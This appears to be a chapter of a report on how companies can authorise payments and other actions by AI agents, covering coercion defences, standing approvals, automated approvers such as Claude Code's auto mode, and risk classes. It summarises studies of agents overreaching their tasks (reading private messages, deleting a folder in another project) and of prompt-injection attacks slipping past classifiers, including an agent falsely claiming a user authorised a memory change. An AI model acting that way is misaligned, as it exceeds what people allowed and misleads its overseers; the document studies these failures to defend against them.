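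Brazil's central bank launched Pix, an instant payment system, in November 2020. Criminals soon began to abduct people briefly and force them to transfer money by phone, a crime known as lightning kidnapping. Police reported that these kidnappings rose by nearly 40 percent in 2021, according to PYMNTS's *Brazil Limits Pix Payments Amid Kidnapping Spree*.

That October the Banco Central do Brasil capped the total that one person can send to other individuals between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m. at 1,000 reais, now about $185. A customer who asks for a higher limit through the bank's app or website has to wait at least 24 hours for it. Without the wait, a kidnapper could get around the cap by making the victim raise it.

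Slides by Duarte (2025) of the central bank show that scheduled payments are exempt, so rent and wages can still be paid at night. A kidnapper could force the victim to schedule a transfer for the morning, but she might be free to cancel it by then.

It is unclear whether the cap reduced kidnappings. In São Paulo state, kidnappings for extortion more than doubled in 2022, the first full year with the cap. Rocha, Passos and colleagues (2023), in *Sou da Paz Analisa Panorama 2022*, suggest that Pix was one of the main causes. The Rio Times' *Kidnappings in São Paulo state reach the highest level in 15 years* reports that more than 90 percent of investigations concerned victims lured through dating apps, rather than people seized while walking home at night.

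The dating-app kidnappings then almost stopped. Police counted 58 in the first half of 2022, 25 in the same period of 2023 and 2 in that of 2024, according to ABCD Jornal's *Registros do 'golpe do amor' passaram de 58 casos, em 2022*, which attributes the fall to detectives breaking up the gangs. The cap was in force throughout, so its introduction doesn't explain the rise or the fall. Without it, there might have been more kidnappings, or the same number with larger losses.

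The cap limits what a kidnapper can get through Pix in one night, but he can hold his victim until it ends at six in the morning. That would make the crime riskier for him and worse for the victim.

### Apple's one-hour delay

Apple's version depends on place instead of time. Thieves had been watching people type their phone passcodes in bars and then stealing the phones, so in January 2024 Apple added Stolen Device Protection to the iPhone. Away from familiar places such as home and work, certain steps require a face or fingerprint, and the passcode no longer works instead. To change the Apple account password or add a new fingerprint, the owner must also wait an hour and pass the check again.

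The delay protects control of the account more than the money in it, since the passcode still works for purchases with Apple Pay. That priority makes sense for an approval system. The intruder at Cisco enrolled new devices after a single accepted request, and an hour's wait with an alert to the owner would have given someone a chance to stop him.

Apple's Stolen Device Protection was designed to protect against a thief who runs off with the phone. A robber who stays with the owner can force her to scan her face as often as he needs, and by default there is no delay at her home, though users can turn the delay on everywhere. Apple doesn't seem to have published figures on how many thefts the feature has foiled.

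### Robberies of cryptocurrency holders

People who hold cryptocurrency attract robbers because one person can often send a fortune in minutes and no bank can reverse the payment. In January 2025, kidnappers in France took David Balland, a co-founder of the hardware-wallet maker Ledger, and his wife from their home. They cut off one of his fingers and demanded a ransom in cryptocurrency from another co-founder. Police freed the couple. That May, prosecutors in New York charged men with holding an Italian investor in a Manhattan house for more than two weeks and torturing him for the password to his bitcoin.

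Both men worked in a business that relies on strong cryptographic keys, but the attackers did not need to break one. The cases also show two limits of the defences below. A captor may be willing to wait much longer than an hour or a day, and he can hold one person to pressure another.

Lists of such attacks come mostly from press reports. They leave out robbers who gave up or chose someone else because the victim couldn't pay without someone else's involvement, so they can't show which defences work.

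### Delays that someone else can cancel

A waiting period helps only if someone who is free to act learns of the payment and can stop it. If only the finance manager gets the notice, a robber can hold her until the money is gone. The gateway should also notify a colleague, over a channel the agent can't reach, and let either of them cancel. Notifying the manager alone may be enough if she was deceived rather than forced, since she can reconsider and cancel before the payment goes out.

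Delay harms urgent work. For example, a factory may need a spare part today from a supplier that won't ship it without payment. But an exception for urgent payments would defeat the purpose of the delay, because fraudsters often claim urgency. Letting a second person release the payment early would be safer than letting the manager declare it urgent. Companies can also approve emergency suppliers' accounts in advance.

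A lower limit on what one person can approve is less disruptive. If the manager can release only 10,000 euros a day on her own, legitimate payments below that still go out immediately, and a robber can't make her release more that day. A company that never pays suppliers at night can also block approvals then. Restricting approvals by location is weaker protection, because an agent or a thief who controls the phone may be able to fake its location, and because people can also be robbed at home or in the office.

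### A second approver in another place

A second approver helps against deception if she has a different source of information, which the signers at Bybit lacked. If she hears the story only from the manager, she will probably find it as convincing as the manager did, and each may assume the other has checked it.

How well a second approver protects against pressure depends on whom that person answers to. A chief executive who is pressuring a manager can also pressure a second approver he employs, but he would find it harder to pressure an outside accountant or a board member.

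Attackers can also coerce both approvers at once, especially if they share an office or a home. This is harder if the two are far apart and the second approver's name isn't on the company's website. The Balland kidnapping raises a more serious objection, because the person asked to pay was safe somewhere else. A second approver may well release the money to save a colleague, and most of us would want her to. Still, she can call the police and stall, which a captive can't do. The company should probably decide beforehand that she may pay, so that nobody has to choose between following a rule and saving someone's life.

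### Duress codes

A duress code is a second PIN that appears to work normally but silently raises an alarm. If a robber forces a manager to approve a payment, she can enter this PIN. The screen then shows a success message, but the gateway holds the payment and alerts someone.

There is almost no evidence of how well this works for payments. The US Federal Trade Commission looked into emergency PINs for cash machines in 2010 and found that no bank had installed them.

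A robber who knows that the company uses duress codes can threaten to punish the victim if the money doesn't arrive, and on a blockchain he can check within minutes. For this reason, some wallets offer a decoy account with a small balance that the victim can hand over. One PIN opens the decoy, and another opens the rest of the money. But a victim who has only one account can't prove that she has nothing more, and a robber who has heard of decoys may keep hurting her.

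A duress code, a second PIN that secretly raises an alarm, is best combined with a delay. If every large payment waits until the next day, the screen looks the same whichever PIN a user types, and a robber can't test her by waiting for the money. She also has to remember, while terrified, a code she has never used, so practice helps. People will sometimes type the code by mistake, so the alarm should first bring a discreet check by someone trained for it. The code must stay out of any document or screen that the agent can read.

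### Taking away the power to approve alone

The defences so far rely on the manager or her colleagues doing something while she is being deceived, pressured or threatened. A company can instead set up its payment system so that no one person can approve a large payment. The manager then has nothing to hide from a robber and no secret code to remember, and she can truthfully tell a bullying superior that she can't approve the payment alone.

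The rule only deters people who know about it and believe it. A robber who doesn't may hurt an approver before he is convinced, so the company should announce the rule publicly but keep the approvers' names private. Shops do much the same when they post a sign saying staff can't open the safe.

The rule also puts anyone who can change it at risk. If an administrator can restore the manager's old limit in a minute, the robber or the boss will target the administrator instead. Raising a limit therefore needs its own second approver and its own delay, much like the day a Pix customer has to wait. The company also needs enough approvers that one absence doesn't stop the payroll. Which payments need these controls depends on how much the company could lose and whether anyone can reverse the payment.

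### Which channels leave room to refuse

No experiment seems to have compared how people respond to approval requests under pressure on different channels, so what follows is mostly inference from how the channels work.

| Channel | Room to consult someone | What it reveals about the approver | Refusing a superior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice or video call | Very little while the caller stays on the line | Her voice, perhaps her face | Hard, because she has to say no to him directly |
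| Workplace chat | Some, though a public thread invites a quick answer | Almost nothing | Hard in a channel he reads, easier in private |
| Email | Hours, unless the message sets a deadline | Almost nothing | Easier, since she can choose her words |
| Push approval or passkey on a phone | Often a few minutes before the request expires | Nothing | Easy if the gateway doesn't show who refused |
| Two people approving separately | Built in, if they talk to each other | The other person may notice that something is wrong | Easier, because he has to persuade both |

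Short expiry times protect against old requests but leave less time to consult anyone. A request that expires in two minutes, as in the CIBA standard's example, leaves no time to call the supplier. The gateway could offer a third button, "ask a colleague", that stops the expiry timer and forwards the request.

The channels that best resist forgery reveal the least about the person using them, and a bank branch reveals much more. UK Finance describes two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 for gutter work and returned to their branch in April 2025 because the roofers wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them and were waiting outside in a van. A member of staff called the police under an emergency scheme, and officers arrested the two men in the van. An app would have shown the bank two properly authenticated payments. Branch staff made 12,034 emergency calls under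 the scheme in 2025 and, by the industry's count, prevented the theft of £58.8 million.

Before an unusual payment, a gateway can have a colleague who knows the manager call her and listen for whether she sounds frightened or keeps repeating someone else's phrases. The call shouldn't count as approval, since an attacker could clone her voice. A robber would be listening too, so a worried colleague should stop the payment without telling her.

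The best-known evidence on refusing a superior comes from a very different setting, Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s. An experimenter told people to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. About 65 percent gave the maximum shock when he was in the room, but only about a fifth did when he gave his orders by telephone, and a tenth did when two supposed fellow participants refused first. Some subjects may have suspected that the shocks were fake, and they weren't risking their salaries, as a finance manager asked to approve a payment might be. Even so, the results are a reason to let her answer on her own phone, away from the person who wants the payment, and to show her when the other approver has already refused.

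## Standing approvals and automated approvers

A finance manager who has to answer every request will eventually approve some without looking, so companies try to reduce the number she has to answer. She can give a standing approval, which she grants once to cover later actions of the same kind, such as "pay this supplier up to 5,000 euros a month". The company can also use an automated approver, a model or classifier that approves or rejects tool calls in her place.

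The usual argument for standing approvals and automated approvers is that attention is scarce and most requests are harmless, so routine requests shouldn't reach a person. This argument also depends on two premises that often go unstated: a rule or a model can tell which requests are routine, and people will spend the attention they save on the requests that still reach them.

The experiments with bank customers and software testers leave little doubt that attention is scarce. Most requests are probably harmless too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a collection of 52 dangerous actions that the agent attempted during employees' real work. The collection is small because the agent has to attempt something dangerous and someone has to catch it. But the fact that most requests are harmless is a weak reason to stop checking them. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent,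 a rule that releases every payment is right 99.9 percent of the time and stops no fraud.

### Rules that people write for themselves

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people can decide in advance what an agent may do. The 113 participants had no professional software background and supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were part of its tasks. The other 7 went beyond them and included reading private messages and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

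Some participants approved or refused each action. Others answered only the ten requests that a model passed to them. The rest first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Every action approved by hand | Model passes on some requests | Participants' own rules |
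|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60 percent | 54 percent | 40 percent |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people's own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action, with a 95 percent interval from 8.1 to 32.1 points. The rules also did worse than the model, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

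Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left them to decide later. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran under this design, a person had approved 133, and only 15 ran because of an "allow" rule. For private information, "never" would have blocked only unwanted actions, but 23 of the 35 participants, who couldn't know in advance what the agent would try, chose "ask".

People who had written rules approved 67 percent of the overreaching requests they saw, compared with 40 percent among people who answered every request, and it isn't clear why. Part of the gap arises because some people who would have refused had already chosen "never" and so saw no request. That can't explain why people with rules blocked less overreach overall, because the overall rate counts the actions that "never" rules stopped. Writing rules may have made people feel protected, but participants reported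 feeling in control under all three designs.

The overreach was mild and no real money was at stake. Someone who approves $12 of travel insurance may simply want it. The four rules were also too broad to be much use to people, since "never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride they had asked for.

Participants who relied on the model had fewer requests to review, but this didn't by itself make them more careful. The model referred all seven overreach actions to them and only three legitimate ones, yet they still approved 46 percent of the overreach, a rate no lower than that of participants who had 18 requests to answer. The session lasted about 11 minutes, which may be too short for fatigue to matter.

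Kodathala and colleagues reached a compatible result in a simulation where each request made careless approval more likely. Attacks succeeded in 35 percent of sessions when the gateway asked about everything, 62 percent when it asked about nothing, and 31 percent when it asked only about amounts and new payees. In the last case, most of the successful attacks used actions that the gateway no longer asked about. The ranking of the three policies changed with how quickly approvers were assumed to tire.

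### Rules that allow almost anything

Yan's participants rarely chose "allow", but many programmers do. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Five percent allow every shell command. Another 43 percent allow any command that starts a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off.

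Many of these users probably meant to allow a harmless script they run twenty times a day, but their rule matches the program's name regardless of what the program does.

Sometimes nobody has to write the rule. Under GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, a tool that no administrator has configured defaults to "Always Allow".

Other rules are clear to people but have no setting that enforces them. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules in CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for Claude Code, and looked for matching controls in the product's permission settings. A classifier found a match for 16.6 percent of the rules, though human checks put the true share well below that. Among rules about authorization and approval, the classifier found a match for 6.9 percent. A setting can block a command or a folder, but none can inspect content to enforce "never commit secrets". Without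 a matching control, such a rule is only an instruction to the model, like the one OpenClaw lost while deleting Summer Yue's mail.

### One careless "allow similar"

A standing approval also makes a single mistake more harmful. In the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built, the approver can tick "allow similar" while approving a request. In their scenario about standing approvals, attacks got past the careless simulated approver in 30 percent of trials without this option and 70 percent with it, because one careless approval also covered similar requests later.

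Suppose a fraudster wants three payments, and the manager approves 30 percent of requests without reading them but catches the fraud whenever she reads one. If each payment needs its own approval, he gets all three in about 3 percent of cases (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If approving one payment also authorizes similar ones, he gets all three in at least 30 percent of cases, and he can get more than three if the approval has no limit.

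The option reduced successful attacks from 20 percent to none for a simulated approver who reads the main fields. Both figures depend on error rates the researchers assumed.

### Permissions with limits

The same gateway limits which actions count as "similar". It builds the permission from the approved tool call and keeps every recipient, account, file path and web address fixed. Only short free text and the amount, up to a cap, may vary. The permission also has a maximum number of uses, a maximum total and an expiry time.

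With limits like these, the finance manager could permit payments of up to 5,000 euros to the account the company has used for years. The 4,800-euro invoice is under the cap, but its account number is different, so the request goes to her for approval.

A standing approval needs a limit on total spending as well as a cap on each payment, because an agent can split a large payment into small ones. In the simulations, splitting worked every time when the gateway had no limit on the total and never when it had one. Google's AP2 lets users approve a budget in advance, but its software counts spending against the budget only if the company that installs it keeps a running total. Without that total, two payments that were each under the budget both went through.

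People also have to be willing to choose a limited permission. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a program that works out what each tool call reads, where the result goes, how sensitive the data is and what the call changes. It then offers the user choices such as "this folder" or "the folder above it", and later calls within the chosen limits run without a prompt.

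In a study, 16 participants granted a lasting permission in 46.3 percent of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3 percent with an ordinary "Always Allow" button. ConLeash let 41.9 percent of tool calls run without asking. Thirteen participants had said beforehand that they use "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. A call outside the limits of a ConLeash permission triggers a new prompt, which the user can refuse, though Yan's participants showed that users may well approve it.

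A standing approval should also be easy to withdraw, because suppliers change banks and employees leave. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found only six that clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. The five commercial agents they tested generally did better, but Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, offered no way to revoke a session's access to a folder. These agents tended to offer either frequent prompts or a model that reviews actions but gives users little explanation or control.

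The agent must not be able to change the approval rules. An agent that can edit the file where its permissions are stored can approve its own actions in advance.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. The mode handles a tool call as follows:

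1. Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read files, run immediately. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow, but auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to run any code.
2. Edits to files within the project also run, because programmers can review them afterwards.
3. Every other call goes to a classifier, which decides quickly whether to block it and leans toward blocking.
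4. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier reasons through the same material before it makes the final decision.
5. If it still blocks the call, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand. An unattended run stops instead.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's text so that it can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removes tool results because they can contain planted instructions. The classifier therefore can't tell whether the agent looked up or made up the number of a job it is trying to cancel.

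Delegation needs a separate check because a classifier monitoring a subagent treats the directing agent's instruction as the user's message, so anything the directing agent requests appears authorized. Auto mode therefore also checks the task when one agent hands it to another.

The second, slower decision reduced wrongful blocks from 8.5 percent to 0.4 percent on 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic's staff. But the whole process missed 17 percent of the 52 dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

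### Auto mode in use and under attack

Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier and compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It used a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, and to judge whether the user had asked for that harm. Serious unintended harm, comparable to deleting rows from a company's live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode.

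This supports auto mode, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If those systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the auto mode rate would look lower for that reason alone.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12 percent of them before Anthropic improved it and 7 percent afterward, but Anthropic had seen some of these attacks while making the improvements. On a set Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught.

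Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09 percent succeeded against Claude models without the classifier, so the result is weak evidence of how well the classifier works. The results for OpenAI's Codex are better evidence that an automated approver can help. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 percent of the time with full access and 5.83 percent of the time with Codex's automated reviewer.

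Auto mode is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Companies can add their own prohibitions. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems (those that serve real customers). It describes auto mode as an improvement on running without approval prompts, but arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

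### Dangerous actions and unauthorized ones

Auto mode blocked most of the plainly dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, but automated approvers do much worse when an action looks ordinary and is wrong only because the user didn't authorize it. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) measured this in three products, then gave the products' approvers an explicit statement of what the user had authorized.

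| Product | Unauthorized actions missed | Missed with the statement | Authorized actions blocked | Blocked with the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67 percent | 8 percent | 42 percent | 2 percent |
| Codex | 92 percent | 20–26 percent | 10 percent | 3 percent |
| Qwen Code | 80 percent | 20 percent | 29 percent | 2 percent |

The samples were small, with 24 to 84 unauthorized actions per product, but the improvements were large. Using a stronger model from the same vendor instead of the statement did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. It reduced them for Claude Code only because the stronger model refused to answer, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict.

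Li and colleagues found the same weakness when they replayed 50 real sessions containing 291 calls that went beyond an earlier permission. ConLeash caught 278 of them, auto mode caught 6, and "Always Allow" caught none. The researchers labeled the calls by ConLeash's own definition of a limit, which favors their system, and they acknowledge that auto mode has a different purpose. Still, one call that auto mode let through deleted a folder in a different project from the one the agent was working on.

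The fraudulent invoice belongs to this class. A payment of 4,800 euros to a supplier is not dangerous in itself, so a classifier that looks for dangerous actions is unlikely to stop it. If the manager has stated that the agent may pay suppliers only at the accounts on file, a classifier or ordinary code can check the payment against that rule. She has to state the rule herself, because an agent that drafts its own authorization could include the new account.

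### Whether a model can give a person's approval

Under Microsoft's ADR 0030, a language model can't supply an approval that has to come from a person. A model can still serve as a classifier in Microsoft's toolkit, and its findings can lead the software to block an action or send it to a person.

Microsoft and Anthropic disagree less than it seems. Microsoft's rule allows a company to decide that an action needs no human approval, and Anthropic wants people to keep reviewing the riskiest changes. The rule does forbid passing off a model's decision as a person's. Michael and Roesner found something close to this in Claude's chatbot. They had set a tool to "Needs approval", but the chatbot sometimes let a model decide without telling them, and once created an email draft that way. They could turn this off only by blocking the tool. A draft does little harm, but a user who chooses "Needs approval"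 will expect to be asked.

Automated approvers warrant caution partly because they may make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose an agent prepares one wrong payment in 100 and its approver misses 10 percent of wrong payments. If their errors are unrelated, one wrong payment gets through in every 1,000 payments. If the approver instead misses every error the agent makes, one gets through in every 100. Auto mode's classifier ran on a Claude model when Anthropic described its design, so it may share some of the agent's misjudgments. Withholding the agent's text and tool results from the classifier keeps a planted instruction from reaching both models directly, but it doesn't remove habits they learned in training.

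Adding a person doesn't fully solve this, because people and models can also fail on the same requests. Anthropic's testers were even less likely to stop a dangerous command if the classifier had missed it.

The other reason is accountability. The Western Australian Government's *ADR 011* (2026), a decision record on AI tools, calls for human accountability and explicit human gates for high-impact actions. A person who approves a payment can explain her decision to a bank or an auditor, and she has a reason to check the request because she may lose her job over a bad one. But if the company sends her a hundred requests a day and she has no time to read them, her approval mostly determines who is blamed for mistakes.

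A company is responsible for the automated approver it chooses and the limits it places on that approver. Its records should therefore name the model, the rule that applied and the person who adopted that rule. They shouldn't list a finance manager as the approver of a payment she never saw.

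## Matching classes of action to channels

The finance manager's attention is limited and the strongest channels are slow, so a company has to decide which actions should require those channels. It can group actions with similar possible harm and reversibility into risk classes, then list the channels that may authorize each class.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) orders twelve kinds of action, from reading data to creating further agents, mainly by whether anyone can undo them. How closely a person supervises the agent is a poor basis for sorting actions. Judged by actions alone, an unsupervised agent that only reads data poses less risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for someone to release with one click.

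### Five questions about an action

Five questions are enough to place most actions:

- Can someone other than the agent undo it before it does harm?
- How much could the company lose if it is wrong?
- Does it affect anyone besides the user, such as colleagues or customers?
- Is the recipient, account or web address new?
- Does it change what the agent may do, or who may approve it?

The answers lead to five classes:

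| Class | Actions that belong to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | They change nothing and touch no restricted information | Open last quarter's invoices |
| Own work | They change only the agent's workspace, and a person can undo them | Edit a draft report |
| Routine | They affect others or spend money, but the recipient is known and the possible loss is under the company's cap | Pay a known supplier 900 euros |
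| Serious | They involve a new recipient, restricted information or a possible loss above the cap | Make the first payment to a new account |
| Control | They change permissions, approvers, channels or limits, or exceed what one person may release | Enroll a new approver's phone |

An action belongs to the highest class that any answer puts it in. If the company averaged the answers instead, a fraudster could lower the class of a payment to a new account by keeping the amount small.

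The agent shouldn't classify its own actions. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, warns that hidden text could cause a language model to rate a dangerous request as low-risk. It recommends fixed rules, with the option of adding a model's assessment that the rules then check. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval pattern that applies rules forbidding actions first, then rules allowing them. A person decides whatever the rules don't cover, so a request to use an unclassified tool goes to a person.

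The rules also can't rely on the agent's account of where a task came from. In one simulated attack by Kodathala and colleagues, the agent claimed that a user had asked it to save something to its memory. The policy allowed such changes without approval, so the attack succeeded under all nine approval designs.

### Forty euros, a shared folder and an ordinary email

An agent's payment of 40 euros to an account the company has never paid should usually be classed as serious, despite the small amount. If the gateway counts every previously paid account as known, it would treat a later payment of 4,800 euros to the same account as routine.

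The rule may be too strict for an agent that buys small items from a different web shop every day. A company using such an agent could let the gateway release small first payments as routine, up to a combined monthly limit for all new accounts. The gateway would keep treating each account as new until someone approved the account itself, which would count as a serious action.

Deleting a shared folder is routine if the storage service keeps deleted files for 30 days, the agent cannot empty the bin, and somebody will notice the deletion in that time and can restore the folder without the agent's help. If any of these conditions fails, the deletion is serious. Even when they all hold, it is routine rather than harmless, because colleagues lose the folder for a while.

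The hardest case is the email to the auditor in Hossain and colleagues' study. The recipient is known and the message costs nothing, so the email looks routine when judged by the questions. The harm is in the attachment, which the agent built from invoice rows the user had told it not to send. To classify the email correctly, the gateway needs information about where the attachment came from.

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that keeps this record. When the agent writes a file, the monitor records every source the agent drew on, and later copies of the file carry the same record. Before the agent sends anything, the monitor compares the file's history with the user's restriction and returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation or unknown. In the configuration they tested, the system blocks violations and unknown cases.

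The monitor detected 89.2 percent of 120 violations. When it could block actions, the share of harmful actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3 to 5.0 percent, with little disruption to legitimate work. A file that contains only totals is also derived from the raw rows, so the monitor has to check how the agent made the file as well as the data it used.

The record also has to accompany files passed from one agent to another. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* points out that several agents can together carry out an action that none could perform alone, for example when one retrieves data and others use it.

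### How payment law ties proof to risk

European payment law requires less proof for smaller payments. Under the European Commission's 2018 regulation, a bank may skip strong authentication for a remote payment of up to 30 euros if earlier payments of this kind since the customer last authenticated either total no more than 100 euros or number no more than five. The British version, FCA's *Article 16 Low-value transactions*, sets the limits at £25, £85 and five payments. For contactless payments, EBA's *Currency conversion of the EUR thresholds contained in the RTS* cites a limit of 50 euros per payment, also with a limit on the total.

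A thief will sometimes succeed under these exemptions, but they limit how much he can take. The 4,800-euro invoice is 160 times the limit for a remote payment.

The regulation also lets customers keep a list of trusted payees. A bank may skip strong authentication for payments to a listed payee, but must require it whenever the customer creates or changes the list. Adding a payee therefore needs stronger proof than the payments that follow, even though it moves no money. The same reasoning applies to the 40-euro payment. Zammit and Savona, lawyers who analyzed the planned replacement rules, say the new text keeps strong authentication and clarifies the exemptions for small payments, trusted payees and payments a bank's analysis rates as low-risk.

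### Login levels and dual authorization

NIST's login guidelines define three levels of proof, and organizations choose a level based on the harm a false login could cause. The lowest accepts a single factor, such as a password, and the middle one requires two. The highest requires a phishing-resistant key that nobody can copy off the device, which excludes passkeys that sync between devices.

These levels describe logins rather than actions. A company can use them to decide how strong an approver's key must be, but it has to add its own way to bind each approval to a specific action, as well as a trusted display.

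NIST's catalog of security controls, SP 800-53, includes dual authorization, in which two people must approve the commands an organization designates. The catalog tells organizations to weigh the risks of requiring two approvals where safety depends on an immediate response.

### Guidance written for agents

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring a person's approval before any high-impact action. They also recommend that system designers or operators, not the agent, decide when approval is necessary.

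For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest approval by several agents, although agents that run on the same model may share its errors. For high-stakes actions, they add approval by a person. They also advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice would rule out an agent that pays 4,800-euro invoices.

NIST is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, its cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, published a concept paper titled *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST uses the paper to ask industry and government how organizations should identify, authenticate and control agents, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

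Technical guides agree about the extremes and differ about the middle:

| Source | Runs without approval | Middle | Requires the strictest approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Reading | One reviewer for low-risk changes | Payments, deletions, messages to outsiders |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* | Low-risk, reversible, routine actions | A notice, with about 30 seconds to cancel | High-risk, irreversible or costly actions |
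| *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) | Low-risk reading | Checks by a server | Payments, deletions, messages to outsiders, software releases, permission changes |
| *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) | Reading, and work in the user's own project | Riskier changes elsewhere need a yes | Submitting a computing job |

*PegasusAI Studio* describes a working system for scientific computing. Its users can turn off confirmation for ordinary commands, but the agent must still ask before submitting a job.

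None of these schemes specifies which channel an approval needs. AWS comes closest by listing approval outside the agent's own channel as one option for higher-risk actions, but it leaves the choice to each company's risk policy. Elsewhere it suggests delivering approval requests through whatever channel suits the reviewers, including email.

### What practitioners go by

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they decide on agents' requests and then surveyed 115 others. The 107 who answered the questions on permissions gave these responses:

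| Request or circumstance | Response | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent only wants to read | More likely to grant | 98.1 percent |
| The agent works in an isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82.2 percent |
| The access has clear bounds | More likely to grant | 81.3 percent |
| The agent wants to delete files | Less likely to grant | 69.2 percent |
| The request doesn't fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3 percent |
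| The agent wants sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7 percent |
| The agent wants email or other personal information | Would never grant | 58.9 percent |
| The agent wants full control of the computer | Would never grant | 56.1 percent |

The reading class has to exclude restricted information. As the first and sixth rows show, nearly everyone is comfortable with an agent that only reads, but most would keep it away from sensitive data altogether.

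The five questions do not cover whether a request fits the task, because that is very hard to judge with fixed rules. The person approving the request can judge it, provided the display shows her original instruction next to the action.

These are volunteers' self-reports and are probably flattering. Almost half said they read requests carefully, while the professional testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only about one dangerous command in seven. A third of those surveyed also admitted becoming less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines, so software shouldn't treat them as a preference. A gateway therefore shouldn't move an action to a lower class just because the manager has approved it fifty times.

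### The classes and their channels

The table below combines the classes of action with the evidence on channels. Entries marked M rest at least partly on measurement, and those marked A rest on argument. The measurements of binding and trusted displays come from tests in which software took the approver's place.

| Class | What the channel must provide | Channels that qualify | Channels that don't | If no answer comes |
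|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Nothing, but the gateway keeps a log (A) | No approval needed (A) | None | The action runs (A) |
| Own work | Notice and a way to undo (A) | Any, including the agent's chat (A) | None | The action runs, and a person can still undo it (A) |
| Routine | Independence (A), binding (M), trusted display (M) | A standing approval with limits (M); a button that the gateway posts in workplace chat (A); a confirmation window the agent can't control (M) | A typed yes in the agent's chat (A); an agent-written summary (M); a one-time code (M); a reply by email or text (A) | The gateway holds the action, then cancels it (A) |
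| Serious | The same, plus a signature for this exact action from a device the agent can't reach (A); for a new account, a check outside the request (A) | A passkey on a separate phone, with a page from the gateway (A); a token with its own screen, if the details fit (A) | A chat button (A); a plain push approval or number matching (M); a call alone (M); a standing approval (A) | The gateway asks a named deputy, then refuses (A) |
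| Control | The same from two people with separate sources of information, plus a delay (A) | Two passkeys or tokens on separate devices (A) | Any single approver (A); an automated approver (A); account recovery by email (A) | The old settings stay in force (A) |

The separate phone is the most debatable entry, because it added no measured protection in the tests by Kodathala and colleagues. If the agent can't access the manager's laptop, a passkey stored there would also meet the requirement for serious actions.

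Slack and Teams qualify only for routine actions, and only if the gateway posts the button and checks the account used to press it. Someone who steals an account can still release a payment under the cap, but the cap limits the damage.

The last column requires a choice about what to do when an approval times out. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for enforcing company rules on agents, allows either ending or holding the action. Holding works for a payment that will still be correct tomorrow, but ending is better for an order at today's price, because a late approval could let the agent buy at a price the manager never saw. AWS recommends passing the request to a second reviewer and normally blocking the action if nobody answers.

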